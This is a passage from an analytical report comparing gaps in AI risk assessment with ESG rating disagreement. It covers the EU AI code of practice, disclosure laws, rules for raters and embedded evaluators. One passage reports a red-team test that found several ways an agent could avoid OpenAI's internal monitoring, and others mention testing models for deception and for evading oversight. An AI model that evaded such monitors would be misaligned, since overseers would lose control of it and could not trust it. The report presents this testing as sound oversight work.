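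The decline in environmental reporting is stronger evidence for this explanation. Electricity use did not become harder to measure between 2022 and 2025, and an employee whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed blamed companies' fear of looking bad.

Incentives might also explain why companies prefer some tests to others. A high score on a hacking test is alarming, but it shows customers that the model is good at difficult technical work. A study showing that customers get worse at their jobs has no such advantage. A company that fixed the problem could even lose users, since people rated Claude's most disempowering conversations higher than average.

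But Anthropic published that finding about its own product, and Google published the failure of its own training penalty. Perhaps a reputation for honesty is also good for business. If so, incentives could explain both publishing a bad result and hiding it, but would predict very little unless someone could say in advance which a company would choose.

### Division of labor

A company could reasonably say that it should test its model and leave the study of society to governments and researchers. OpenAI took roughly this position on persuasion. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views and supports laws on labeling AI-generated content, but it does both outside the framework.

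Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many hands problem" that supports part of this argument. One company may develop a model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may use the agent, so responsibility for the agent's actions is split among them. They also argue that rules for individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents. This doesn't mean that anyone else is watching for those risks.

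The gaps in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* clearly reflect a division of labor. The report leaves bias, privacy and environmental effects to other bodies but keeps chapters on labor markets and human autonomy. If ease of measurement had determined which topics to include, the report would probably have done the reverse, because researchers have plenty of bias benchmarks and no good way to add up small losses of autonomy across a society.

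The arrangement works only if governments and researchers can do their share. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced AI recommended expanding the European Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for the Commission. A year later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Some of the necessary data, such as private conversations with chatbots, also belong to the companies, so money alone would not solve the problem.

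### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", as the Act defines them. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but regulators presume that those who follow it are obeying the Act. According to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support, while Meta refused to sign.

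Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company identifies risks on two tracks. On one track are four specified risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offense, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks
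- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

On the other track, the company draws up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must use the code's examples, which include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

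The code mentions several diffuse risks, but a company can consider one and conclude that it doesn't qualify as a systemic risk. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses and people who use the model. Loss of skill might fail the first condition, because people could also lose skills by relying on an older, weaker model.

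The code lists further characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic. Some, such as speed and the ability of a few people to cause great damage, fit sudden attacks. Others, such as wide reach, knock-on effects and damage that is hard to reverse, fit diffuse risks.

Measurability matters more on the first track. For each of the four specified risks, a company must define measurable levels of model capability and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The code also suggests surveys, interviews and market analysis as sources of information. Under the code, a company could therefore assess its contribution to the concentration of power without a benchmark.

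### How broad should the code be?

The experts who led the drafting worked on the chapter for nine months, with feedback from companies, civil society and other experts, and wrote afterwards that it had required "difficult trade-offs". They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and they feared that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They were mainly concerned about the number of companies, but this reading of the Act excludes harms that less advanced models can also cause.

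In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) think the Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They ask why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, systemic risk comes from the connections between institutions, as when one bank's failure brings down others. They would therefore include failures that several models share, and failures that arise when platforms or governments build AI into their operations.

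Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and covers risks to elections and public well-being. Selecting companies by reach instead of capability makes sense for a harm such as uniformity of information, which depends on how many people use a model. But Hacker and colleagues also cite critics who say the act's list of risks is so open-ended that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms can shape what it means. A broader AI code could have the same problem, because a long list of risks achieves little if companies can read most of them so narrowly that they don't apply.

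### Enforcement and its effects

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

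The best-known inquiry concerns harms with a clear local trace. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because its research exemption may cover testing. A gradual loss of skills would not produce a similar incident to investigate. However, the AI Office has also asked companies how they monitor the use of their models, which could eventually reveal slower harms.

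The law has already affected what at least one company covers. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but it includes harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. The document's coverage of manipulation is thin. It has three capability levels each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and favors monitoring after release. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

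The same document shows how a legal definition can exclude diffuse harm. It uses a threshold from California's law of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A harm that cost society $2 billion in small amounts over ten years would not meet that threshold.

Still, the law can't be the original reason for the gaps. In 2023, before the AI Act was in force, Weidinger and colleagues found that most evaluations examined only what a model produces. Earlier assessment practices may also have influenced the code, since its list of specified risks took existing international approaches into account.

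### A test with four cells

If difficulty of measurement explains the gaps, we would expect assessors to cover harms that are easy to measure and neglect those that are hard. The table gives one documented example of each combination of easy or hard to measure and covered or neglected. "Measure" here means measuring the harm itself, not a proxy for it.

| | Assessed | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to measure | Harmful answers: as predicted | Electricity use: counts against |
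| Hard to measure | Biological attack: counts against | Concentration of power: as predicted |

The two cases that fit the measurement explanation are weaker evidence for it than they look, because other explanations predict them too. Harmful answers can embarrass a company in the news, so it has a commercial reason to test for them. Concentration of power is hard to measure, but companies could also neglect it for other reasons. A company has little reason to publicize its own power, no company controls the whole market, and the EU code lets companies decide whether the risk is systemic.

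Difficulty of measurement fails to explain two cases. A developer can measure the electricity its computers use, yet fewer than half of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined mentioned environmental impact. Incentives explain this omission better than difficulty of measurement does. Nobody can measure deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack that hasn't happened, yet leading developers work hard to test for that risk. The obvious explanation is how severe such an attack would be.

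Other examples also don't fit the idea that gaps occur where risks are hard to measure. The six popular benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied had no questions on evading human oversight, although OpenAI tests for it. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on existential safety, although nobody can measure it directly.

These examples show that the measurability explanation has exceptions, but not how common they are. To find out, researchers would need a long list of risks. One group would judge how hard each risk is to measure, and another group, without seeing those judgments, would check which risks assessors cover.

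### A proxy test for one model

The examples better fit a narrower version of the explanation, in which assessors cover a risk when they can run even a proxy test for it on one model before release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes close to stating this as a rule when it describes the company's tracked categories as established areas "where we have mature evaluations".

| Risk | Can assessors test one model before release? | Do they usually cover it? | Fits the narrower claim? |
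|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological attack | Yes, by proxy | Yes, at leading developers | Yes |
| Loss of human skills | Not without a long study of users | No | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | No | Yes |
| Electricity use | Yes | Often not | No |
| Persuasion | Yes, by proxy | Not in OpenAI's own framework | No |

The biological attack now fits, because assessors can test a model's knowledge of virology today. Loss of skill also fits, because researchers can measure it only by studying people over time. Electricity use and persuasion remain exceptions, so having a test doesn't guarantee that a risk is covered. A test isn't always necessary either, since the existential safety grades rest mostly on expert judgment. But it does seem close to necessary for a risk to appear in a developer's tests before release.

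A proxy test is most useful when a low score can rule out a danger. For example, a model that knows almost nothing about viruses can't give a terrorist much help with them. OpenAI uses some of its tests this way, and says a high score on them does not prove a model has reached a dangerous level. A similar test for skill loss would be much less useful. A model too weak to do anyone's work wouldn't cause people to lose their skills, but nearly every model a company would want to sell is more capable than that. The test would flag almost all of them without showing which ones did more damage.

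The narrower claim may also reverse cause and effect. Assessors may lack tests for diffuse risks partly because few people have thought those risks important enough to pay for developing tests. Experts had to write the Virology Capabilities Test, and they presumably did so because they were already worried about biological weapons. OpenAI likewise says it is investing in better evaluations for the risks on its research list.

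One way to separate the explanations is to see what developers do once a test becomes available. Other developers could now use Anthropic's published instructions to look for disempowering conversations. If most do, the lack of a test was probably a major obstacle, but if they don't, a better explanation would be incentives or a belief that the problem is someone else's job.

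## Do disclosure rules, rules for raters and independent checks help?

Governments and researchers have tried to fix ESG ratings by making companies disclose more, regulating the raters, combining ratings so that errors cancel out, and encouraging outsiders to check companies' figures. Each remedy has an AI version, but most of these are too new to have results.

### More disclosure

If raters disagree because they lack information, they should disagree less when companies publish more. Credit ratings and forecasts of company profits do tend to converge when disclosure improves, but the evidence on ESG ratings is mixed.

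Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagreed more when companies disclosed more. They studied MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters ratings of 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. The standard deviation of a company's ratings, their measure of disagreement, averaged 12.3 points on a 100-point scale. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score based on how much ESG data a company publishes. When they compared each company with itself over time, a disclosure score 15 points higher went with 1.41 points more disagreement, about 11% of the average. The version published in 2022 has the same main finding.

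Their explanation is that raters find it easy to grade a company that publishes nothing on an important subject. If its competitors report on the subject, raters tend to assume that the company performs badly. If hardly anyone in the industry does, they tend to assume average performance. Once the company publishes figures, each rater has to choose which ones to use and decide how good they are.

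Suppose a construction company publishes nothing about safety, and two raters each give it 30 out of 100. It then reports that minor injuries have halved and that two workers have died. One rater looks at injuries and raises the score to 70, while the other looks at deaths and lowers it to 20. Their scores now differ by 50 points, but they had agreed before only because they made the same guess.

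Similarly, when the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 pages to 98, Thomson Reuters raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

Environmental and social disclosures accounted for most of the effect. Christensen and colleagues suggest that governance disclosures mattered less because people broadly agree on what good governance is. That is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' finding that governance ratings correlate less across raters than environmental or social ratings do. The suggested explanation also assumes that raters fill gaps in similar ways, but they don't always. Where data are missing, MSCI appears to assume average performance and FTSE the worst.

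Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?* Raters disagreed less about American companies that chose to publish an ESG report. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022), they add that raters disagreed less when the reports were longer and more when the reports were more positive.

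Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Christensen and colleagues looked at how much data a company publishes, while Kimbrough and colleagues looked at whether it publishes a report and how the report is written. A report can explain what a figure covers and why it changed, which may help raters interpret it the same way. A longer list of figures gives raters more to choose from, so they may disagree more.

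The companies also differed. American companies that volunteer a report may already be easier to rate, perhaps because they keep better records, so the report may not be why raters agree more. Conclusions about the United States also may not hold across 69 countries. Kimbrough and three colleagues later reviewed 51 papers in *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the type of disclosure and the institutions around it.

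Mandatory disclosure offers a better test of cause and effect because companies can't choose whether to take part. Christensen and colleagues compared companies before and after their country or stock exchange introduced a broad mandate, using companies without a mandate as the comparison group. The mandates increased disclosure, and disagreement rose too. But much of this evidence comes from a few countries, and companies in some places, such as Greece, disclosed little despite the rules. Christensen and colleagues expect the effect to shrink or reverse as raters settle on common measures.

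Disclosure mandates can be useful even if raters still disagree. HKU Business School's *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* describes research finding that shares became easier to trade after countries introduced mandates, which suggests that investors found the information useful. But better-informed investors don't necessarily make companies behave better. De Villiers and colleagues (2024) found no improvement in European companies' social and environmental performance after an EU reporting directive took effect in 2017, either over time or compared with American companies.

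Some regulators have become less keen on mandates. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had planned to make sustainability reporting compulsory for listed companies, but Holder (2026), in *'Comply or explain'*, reports that the FCA dropped the plan in October. Companies will instead be able to explain why they haven't complied.

### Disclosure laws for AI

A system card was originally much like a voluntary ESG report, since the developer decided whether to publish one and what to put in it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made part of this compulsory. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a transparency report with each new model of this kind. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state to what extent outside evaluators took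 part. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure to the regulator. A company that follows the code of practice sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that the Act classifies as posing a systemic risk. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore have a lot of information that scorecard publishers never see.

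The ESG evidence gives little reason to expect longer system cards to make scorecards agree. A developer might report that a new model refuses more harmful requests but gives more dangerous answers when it doesn't refuse. One assessor could reasonably raise the model's grade and another lower it.

Disclosure can still widen what assessments cover, because an assessor can't grade what nobody publishes. For example, if a law made companies reveal what they spend on preventing model theft, the Future of Life Institute could add that spending to its index.

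Neither law does much to improve the assessment of diffuse risks. Because SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk applies to a single incident, a developer could comply fully without mentioning effects on its users' skills. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, which suits harms that happen at an identifiable moment. Under the EU code, the company decides whether diffuse harms qualify as systemic risks.

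### Rules for ESG raters

ESG raters disagree partly because they measure different things, and their customers often don't know which. Raters may also have a reason to overrate a company that buys other services from them. The EU addressed both problems in *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), under which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters.

Raters have to publish their methods, models and main assumptions. According to the text on Lexaris, the regulation's third annex also requires them to state whether a rating measures risks, impacts or both, and what subjects it covers. A reader could then tell that a high rating for a bottling plant concerns the company's profits and not the farms that share its groundwater.

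The European Parliament's *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities* sets out the rules on conflicts of interest. A rater may not offer consulting, auditing, credit ratings, banking or several other services from the same legal entity. The parent company can still own a consultancy if the rating business is separate.

Under the 2024 political agreement, as described by IEU Monitoring (2024), raters may publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings. If they combine the three into one score, they have to disclose how much each counts. An investor who cares only about pollution can then disregard how well a company is governed.

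Raters won't necessarily agree more on separate scores than on combined ones. In Berg and colleagues' data, they agreed no better on any of the three parts than on the overall ratings. Publishing the weights will probably do little to reduce disagreement either, since differences in weights explained very little of it. These rules are valuable because they make it clearer what a rater has done, but raters can still measure the same subject in incompatible ways.

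It is also too early to know what the rules have achieved. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, they began to apply on 2 July 2026, and the deadline for existing raters to seek authorization or recognition is 2 November. Raters that applied can keep operating until ESMA decides. Small raters qualify for lighter requirements for three years. Linklaters reports that some of the detailed rules came out only on 28 July and apply retroactively.

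The UK is further behind. Under the final rules in the FCA's *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorization from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The rules cover transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. Wraight (2026) notes in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* that the rules don't prescribe a methodology or a particular view of sustainability.

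*ESG ratings providers*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, compares the EU rules with the FCA's earlier draft. The draft relied on barriers to the flow of information inside a firm and on regular reports to its senior managers about conflicts of interest. It also required raters to have a complaints procedure open to anyone with an interest in a rating, and let them withhold trade secrets if they disclosed other information instead.

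India and Japan acted earlier. India's securities regulator began registering ESG raters in 2023. A rater there must charge either investors or the rated companies for its ratings, not both. It must also offer a "core" rating based on information that a third party has checked. Japan's financial regulator published a voluntary code in December 2022. Raters that endorse the code agree to follow its principles on quality, independence and transparency, or explain why they don't.

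| Scheme | In force | Methods | Conflicts of interest | Environmental, social and governance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Since July 2026 | Raters must publish them | Some services need a separate legal entity | Separate scores, or one score with published weights |
| UK | From June 2028 | Raters must explain them but can choose their own | Raters must identify and manage them | No prescribed method |
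| India | Since 2023 | Raters must publish them and offer a core rating | Raters must choose who pays | The core rating is an extra score based on checked data |
| Japan | Voluntary since 2022 | Raters agree to explain them | Raters agree to manage them | No prescribed method |

Lukács and Molnár (2025), in *Companies' ESG performance under soft and hard regulation environment*, looked for signs that such rules help by comparing Sustainalytics, S&P Global and Refinitiv ratings for the 50 largest listed companies in each of five countries. According to Mirova's summary of the study, average divergence between the ratings was lowest in Japan, at 48 on their measure, and highest in China, at 82, with the United States at 72. India resembled Japan, while Germany resembled the United States and China despite the EU's strict reporting rules. Mirova concludes that overseeing raters matters more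 than whether the rules are compulsory, and that disclosure rules are not enough by themselves.

That is a lot to conclude from five countries at a single point in time. Japanese and American companies differ in many other ways, including their mix of industries. The same three international raters graded companies in all five countries, probably with similar methods, so it isn't obvious how a Japanese code would make them agree about Toyota but not about Ford. A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing, and researchers may be able to make one in Europe in a few years.

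### Rules for AI scorecards

No comparable rules seem to exist for people who grade AI companies. If a government copied the EU's rules for ESG raters, SaferAI, for example, would probably have to put its consulting work, such as its help with G42's safety framework, in a separate legal entity.

A law copied from the ESG ratings rules might not cover SaferAI, however. The EU exempts nonprofits that publish ESG ratings for non-commercial purposes, and the UK exempts journalists, academics and charities under certain conditions. Under the same exemptions, the Future of Life Institute could probably keep publishing its index without authorization, while a commercial tester such as Gray Swan might need authorization.

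The duty to state what a rating covers would be more useful for AI. Only about half of the people in EuroSafeAI's small survey said they understood what its score leaves out. A scorecard could print a short list of omitted subjects beside the grade. The assessment would cover no more than before, but readers would be less likely to mistake a good score on weapons and cyberattacks for a good score on everything.

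### Combining several ratings

An investor who can't make raters agree can still use several of them to reduce the effect of their errors. Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, treat each rating as a noisy measurement:

Rating = true performance + error

They wanted to know how strongly a company's ESG performance is related to the returns on its shares. With ratings from one rater, A, a researcher would normally calculate:

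Simple estimate = Cov(returns, A) / Var(A)

Cov, or covariance, measures how far two things rise and fall together, and Var, or variance, measures how much one thing varies. A's errors make its ratings vary more without making them any better at predicting returns. They increase the bottom of the fraction but not the top, so the estimate is too small. The solution is to bring in a second rater, B:

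Corrected estimate = Cov(returns, B) / Cov(A, B)

If A's errors are unrelated to B's, the two ratings move together only because both reflect true performance, so the errors don't affect the denominator. They don't affect the numerator either, as long as B's errors are unrelated to returns.

In an invented example, true performance has a variance of 1, each rater's errors have a variance of 1.5, and each extra unit of performance goes with 2 extra points of returns. The simple estimate is 2 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8, less than half the true figure of 2. The corrected estimate is 2 / 1 = 2.

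When Berg, Kölbel and colleagues applied the correction to real ratings, the estimated relationship grew by a factor of 2.6 on average. This implies that errors made up roughly 60% of the variation in a typical rating. In simulations, their method also did better than averaging the ratings.

The correction works less well when raters make the same mistakes. If both raters take a flattering sustainability report at face value, their errors will be correlated. If the errors in the example have a covariance of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, which is better than 0.8 but still a third too low.

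It also can't recover a harm that every rater leaves out. Suppose a company's total harm has two unrelated parts that vary equally. All the raters measure the first part, such as pollution, with the same independent errors as before, but none measures the second, such as lobbying. The table shows how well the average of their ratings would track each quantity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Number of raters averaged | Correlation with the part they measure | Correlation with total harm |
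|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Adding raters removes the errors, but the correlation between the average rating and total harm can never exceed 0.71. With enough raters the average would look extremely reliable, and no one could tell from the ratings that half of the variation in harm was missing. The correlation could be higher only if the omitted harm tended to rise with the measured harm, as it might if polluting companies also lobbied more.

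AI researchers could combine safety benchmarks in the same way, but the method would fail more easily. Desai and colleagues found that the correlations between refusal benchmarks were often close to zero. Cov(A, B) would then also be close to zero, and dividing by it would give very unstable results, especially with only a few dozen models.

Other safety benchmarks agree mainly because they all reward general capability. The correction doesn't account for why two tests agree, so it would treat capability as the true safety performance, discard the rest as error, and give researchers a less noisy measurement of capability instead of safety.

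### Checking companies' figures

Raters may also disagree because they trust a company's figures to different degrees. Assurance is meant to help. An outside firm, often an accountancy firm, checks a sustainability report and states whether its information appears reliable.

The evidence that independent checks reduce disagreement among raters is more consistent than the evidence that disclosure alone does. Kimbrough and colleagues found that voluntary reports were more strongly linked to lower disagreement when an outsider, especially an accounting firm, had checked them. In *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting* (2025), Arena, Azzone and colleagues found that such checks reduced disagreement among five raters of large European and American companies.

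The two studies reached different results on reporting standards. Kimbrough and colleagues found that raters disagreed less about companies that used the more advanced levels of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of standards. Arena and colleagues found that adopting standards had no effect. A standard may lead two companies to report the same kind of figure without giving raters more reason to believe it or a method for grading it.

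Companies that pay for assurance may already have better records, so these studies may overstate its effect. Assurance also covers only what a report contains. For example, an accountant can confirm that a factory reported its water use correctly without checking whether the river is running dry.

### Independent assessors at AI companies

AI developers already let some outsiders test their models before release, but often under tight limits. SecureBio had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. The EU's code of practice makes such tests a normal expectation for the models it covers. But a company can skip independent evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators.

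Two companies went further in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

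OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The assessors of Anthropic and OpenAI are less independent than bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiner or refuse entry, whereas both companies chose their assessors and gave them access voluntarily. The assessors may have to consider whether the company will invite them back. ESG raters face a similar conflict of interest when they sell other services to the companies they rate, but no law yet sets out how AI assessors should handle theirs.

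Publication rights matter because a company could otherwise release only the favorable findings. A narrow redaction might remove a password or the details of an attack without changing the conclusion. A long delay could do more damage, because a warning about a model is much less useful after millions of people have used it for months.

Deeper access has already revealed gaps in one company's monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

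Nobody could have found this gap by reading OpenAI's published documents or questioning its chatbot. So independent access can help assessments cover more risks, at least for risks inside one company. These researchers looked for what the company had missed, unlike an accountant checking a sustainability report, who starts from what the company wrote.

Embedded assessors could in principle study some diffuse harms too. Only the company has the conversations that would show whether its users are handing over more of their decisions each year. An assessor with lasting access could track this, which an 18-day test can't do, though the company would have to protect its users' privacy.

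The current assessors were probably not chosen with these risks in mind. METR and Apollo Research mainly test what models can do and whether they deceive or evade control. Transluce and Goodfire specialize in understanding how models behave and work internally. None of the four specializes in studying people. Even an ideal assessor inside OpenAI would see only OpenAI's share of a change that several companies contribute to.

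### Less disagreement or wider coverage?

| Remedy | Does it reduce disagreement? | Does it widen coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Perhaps, if reports explain the figures | Only where companies choose to report on neglected subjects |
| Mandatory disclosure | It may increase disagreement | Yes, if the law names a neglected subject and raters use the data |
| Rules for raters | Too early to tell in the EU and UK; weak evidence from Japan and India | No, but readers can see the gaps more easily |
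| Combining ratings | It reduces the effect of random errors | Only if at least one rater covers the subject |
| Assurance | Probably | No |
| Embedded assessors | Unknown | Yes, within the agreed scope |

Assurance and combining ratings are the remedies with the best evidence for reducing disagreement, but they do almost nothing for a risk that nobody assesses. Combining ratings can even hide a risk that only one rater covers. If only one of six raters grades lobbying, a simple average cuts the weight of that grade to a sixth.

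Wider coverage may also increase disagreement for a while. If next year every AI scorecard included a grade for each company on users' loss of skill, one scorecard's grades might be based on surveys, another's on laboratory experiments and a third's on expert opinion, and the grades would probably conflict. A regulator who judged reform by how closely the scorecards agreed would count this as a failure, even though the scorecards now covered a neglected risk.

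## Does measuring effects on the whole system help?

Better disclosure and independent checks mostly improve what people know about individual companies. Two other ESG reforms try to account for effects on the rest of the world. One requires companies to report the harm they do as well as the risks they face, and the other divides a global limit on carbon emissions among companies. AI researchers have proposed their own ways to track effects on society, but most are new or untried.

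### Double materiality

In corporate reporting, information is material if leaving it out could mislead a reader. Under double materiality, a company has to consider both how a subject such as water could affect its finances and how the company affects people and the environment. It reports on the subject if either effect is important. The bottling plant with deeper wells would therefore have to report the water it takes from nearby farms.

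The EU made this a legal duty in 2022 through its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, then narrowed the directive before most of the companies it covered had to report. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* describes the original scope as listed companies, plus companies that met two of three conditions: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Member states can also excuse companies that had already started reporting but fall below the new limits, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

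The EU argues that the largest companies have the greatest effects and can best afford to report them. That is probably true on average, but whether a company must report depends on its size, not on the harm it does. A chemical company with 900 employees no longer has to report, however much it pollutes.

The amended wording reproduced by EU Monitor keeps double materiality, so a company must still report its effects on sustainability matters as well as their effects on the company. The law firm Arendt writes in *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* that the double materiality assessment still largely determines what a company must report, and that parts of it have become stricter.

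The companies that remain will report much less. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) builds on a draft by EFRAG, the Commission's adviser on reporting standards, which cut the mandatory data points by 61%. Several changes affect harms that are hard to measure:

- The new standards favor numbers over written explanation wherever possible.
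- Companies must report primary microplastics, but not secondary ones. (Secondary microplastics usually come from larger plastic objects breaking down.) The Commission's reasons were feasibility and proportionality.
- Companies have more discretion over whether to consider particular locations when they decide what is material.
- The EU dropped its plan for separate standards for each industry.

EFRAG estimated that the draft would save companies an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. It described the value of the lost information mainly in words, because this value was difficult to quantify. The savings estimate may be correct, but without a comparable figure for the loss, readers can't calculate the net benefit.

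The revised ESRS enter into force on 10 November, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, published in September 2026. They apply to financial years starting in 2027 or later, so nobody can yet study their effects.

Double materiality would add less to AI grades than to ESG ratings, because AI grades already mostly concern harm to other people. Its more useful part is the duty to decide which subjects on a list matter. The EU's AI code of practice already has a similar duty, and in both cases the company decides which subjects matter for itself.

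Even an honest report on one company's harm leaves out whether the world can bear the total.

### Dividing a carbon budget

Science-based climate targets start from a limit on the world's total emissions. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time, so scientists can estimate how much more people can emit before the world passes a given temperature, an amount called the carbon budget. The Science Based Targets initiative, which environmental and business organizations founded in 2015, checks whether companies' targets are consistent with this budget.

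Suppose three companies cause all the world's emissions, a total of 100 million tonnes a year, and the remaining budget is 500 million tonnes. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over T years, the total is:

½ × 100 × T = 500

T is therefore 10 years, and each company must cut a tenth of its current emissions every year. The initiative's simplest method also sets the same percentage cut for every company. For a limit of 1.5°C, that cut has been about 4.2% of a company's starting emissions each year.

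An equal percentage cut gives the largest share of the budget to the company that pollutes most today. The table compares this with dividing the budget according to how much each company produces. Emissions are in millions of tonnes.

| Company | Emissions per year | Share of output | Budget by present emissions | Budget by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20% | 300 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 150 | 150 |
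| C | 10 | 50% | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 500 | 500 |

Both divisions keep the world within the same budget, so climate science doesn't determine which to use. If the shares depend on present emissions, company A benefits from having polluted heavily, and a new company gets nothing. If they depend on output, A has to reach zero emissions in a little over three years, which may be impossible if it makes cement and C makes software.

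For industries such as cement and steel, the initiative has a method based on emissions per tonne of product, so an efficient factory has to cut less than a wasteful one. But, as with water use per unit, if production grew, every company could meet its target while total emissions rose.

Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021), in *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, compared seven methods for setting such targets. They found that a company's target could depend heavily on the method, and that the targets would not necessarily add up to the global allowance. The targets are also voluntary. If B and C complied but A continued as before, A alone would use up the budget in just over eight years.

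### The record of climate targets

Companies with science-based targets have reported large cuts in emissions, but some of these cuts are doubtful. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues studied 115 such companies in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022). The companies' reported emissions from purchased energy fell by about 31% between 2015 and 2019, but by only about 10% when renewable energy certificates were left out. Buying these certificates lets a company count its electricity as renewable, often without causing anyone to generate more renewable power.

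A fall in emissions also doesn't prove that the target caused it. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2023), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies generally reduced their emissions after making climate commitments, but that heavy emitters were less likely to make them. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been the most willing to commit.

Companies can also stop reporting on a target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, science-based or not. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on them.

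Governments could make targets compulsory, but a 2026 EU directive removed large companies' duty to adopt a climate transition plan, according to JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation*. Under the new reporting standards, a company that reports a plan must still disclose if its targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

### AI risks without a budget

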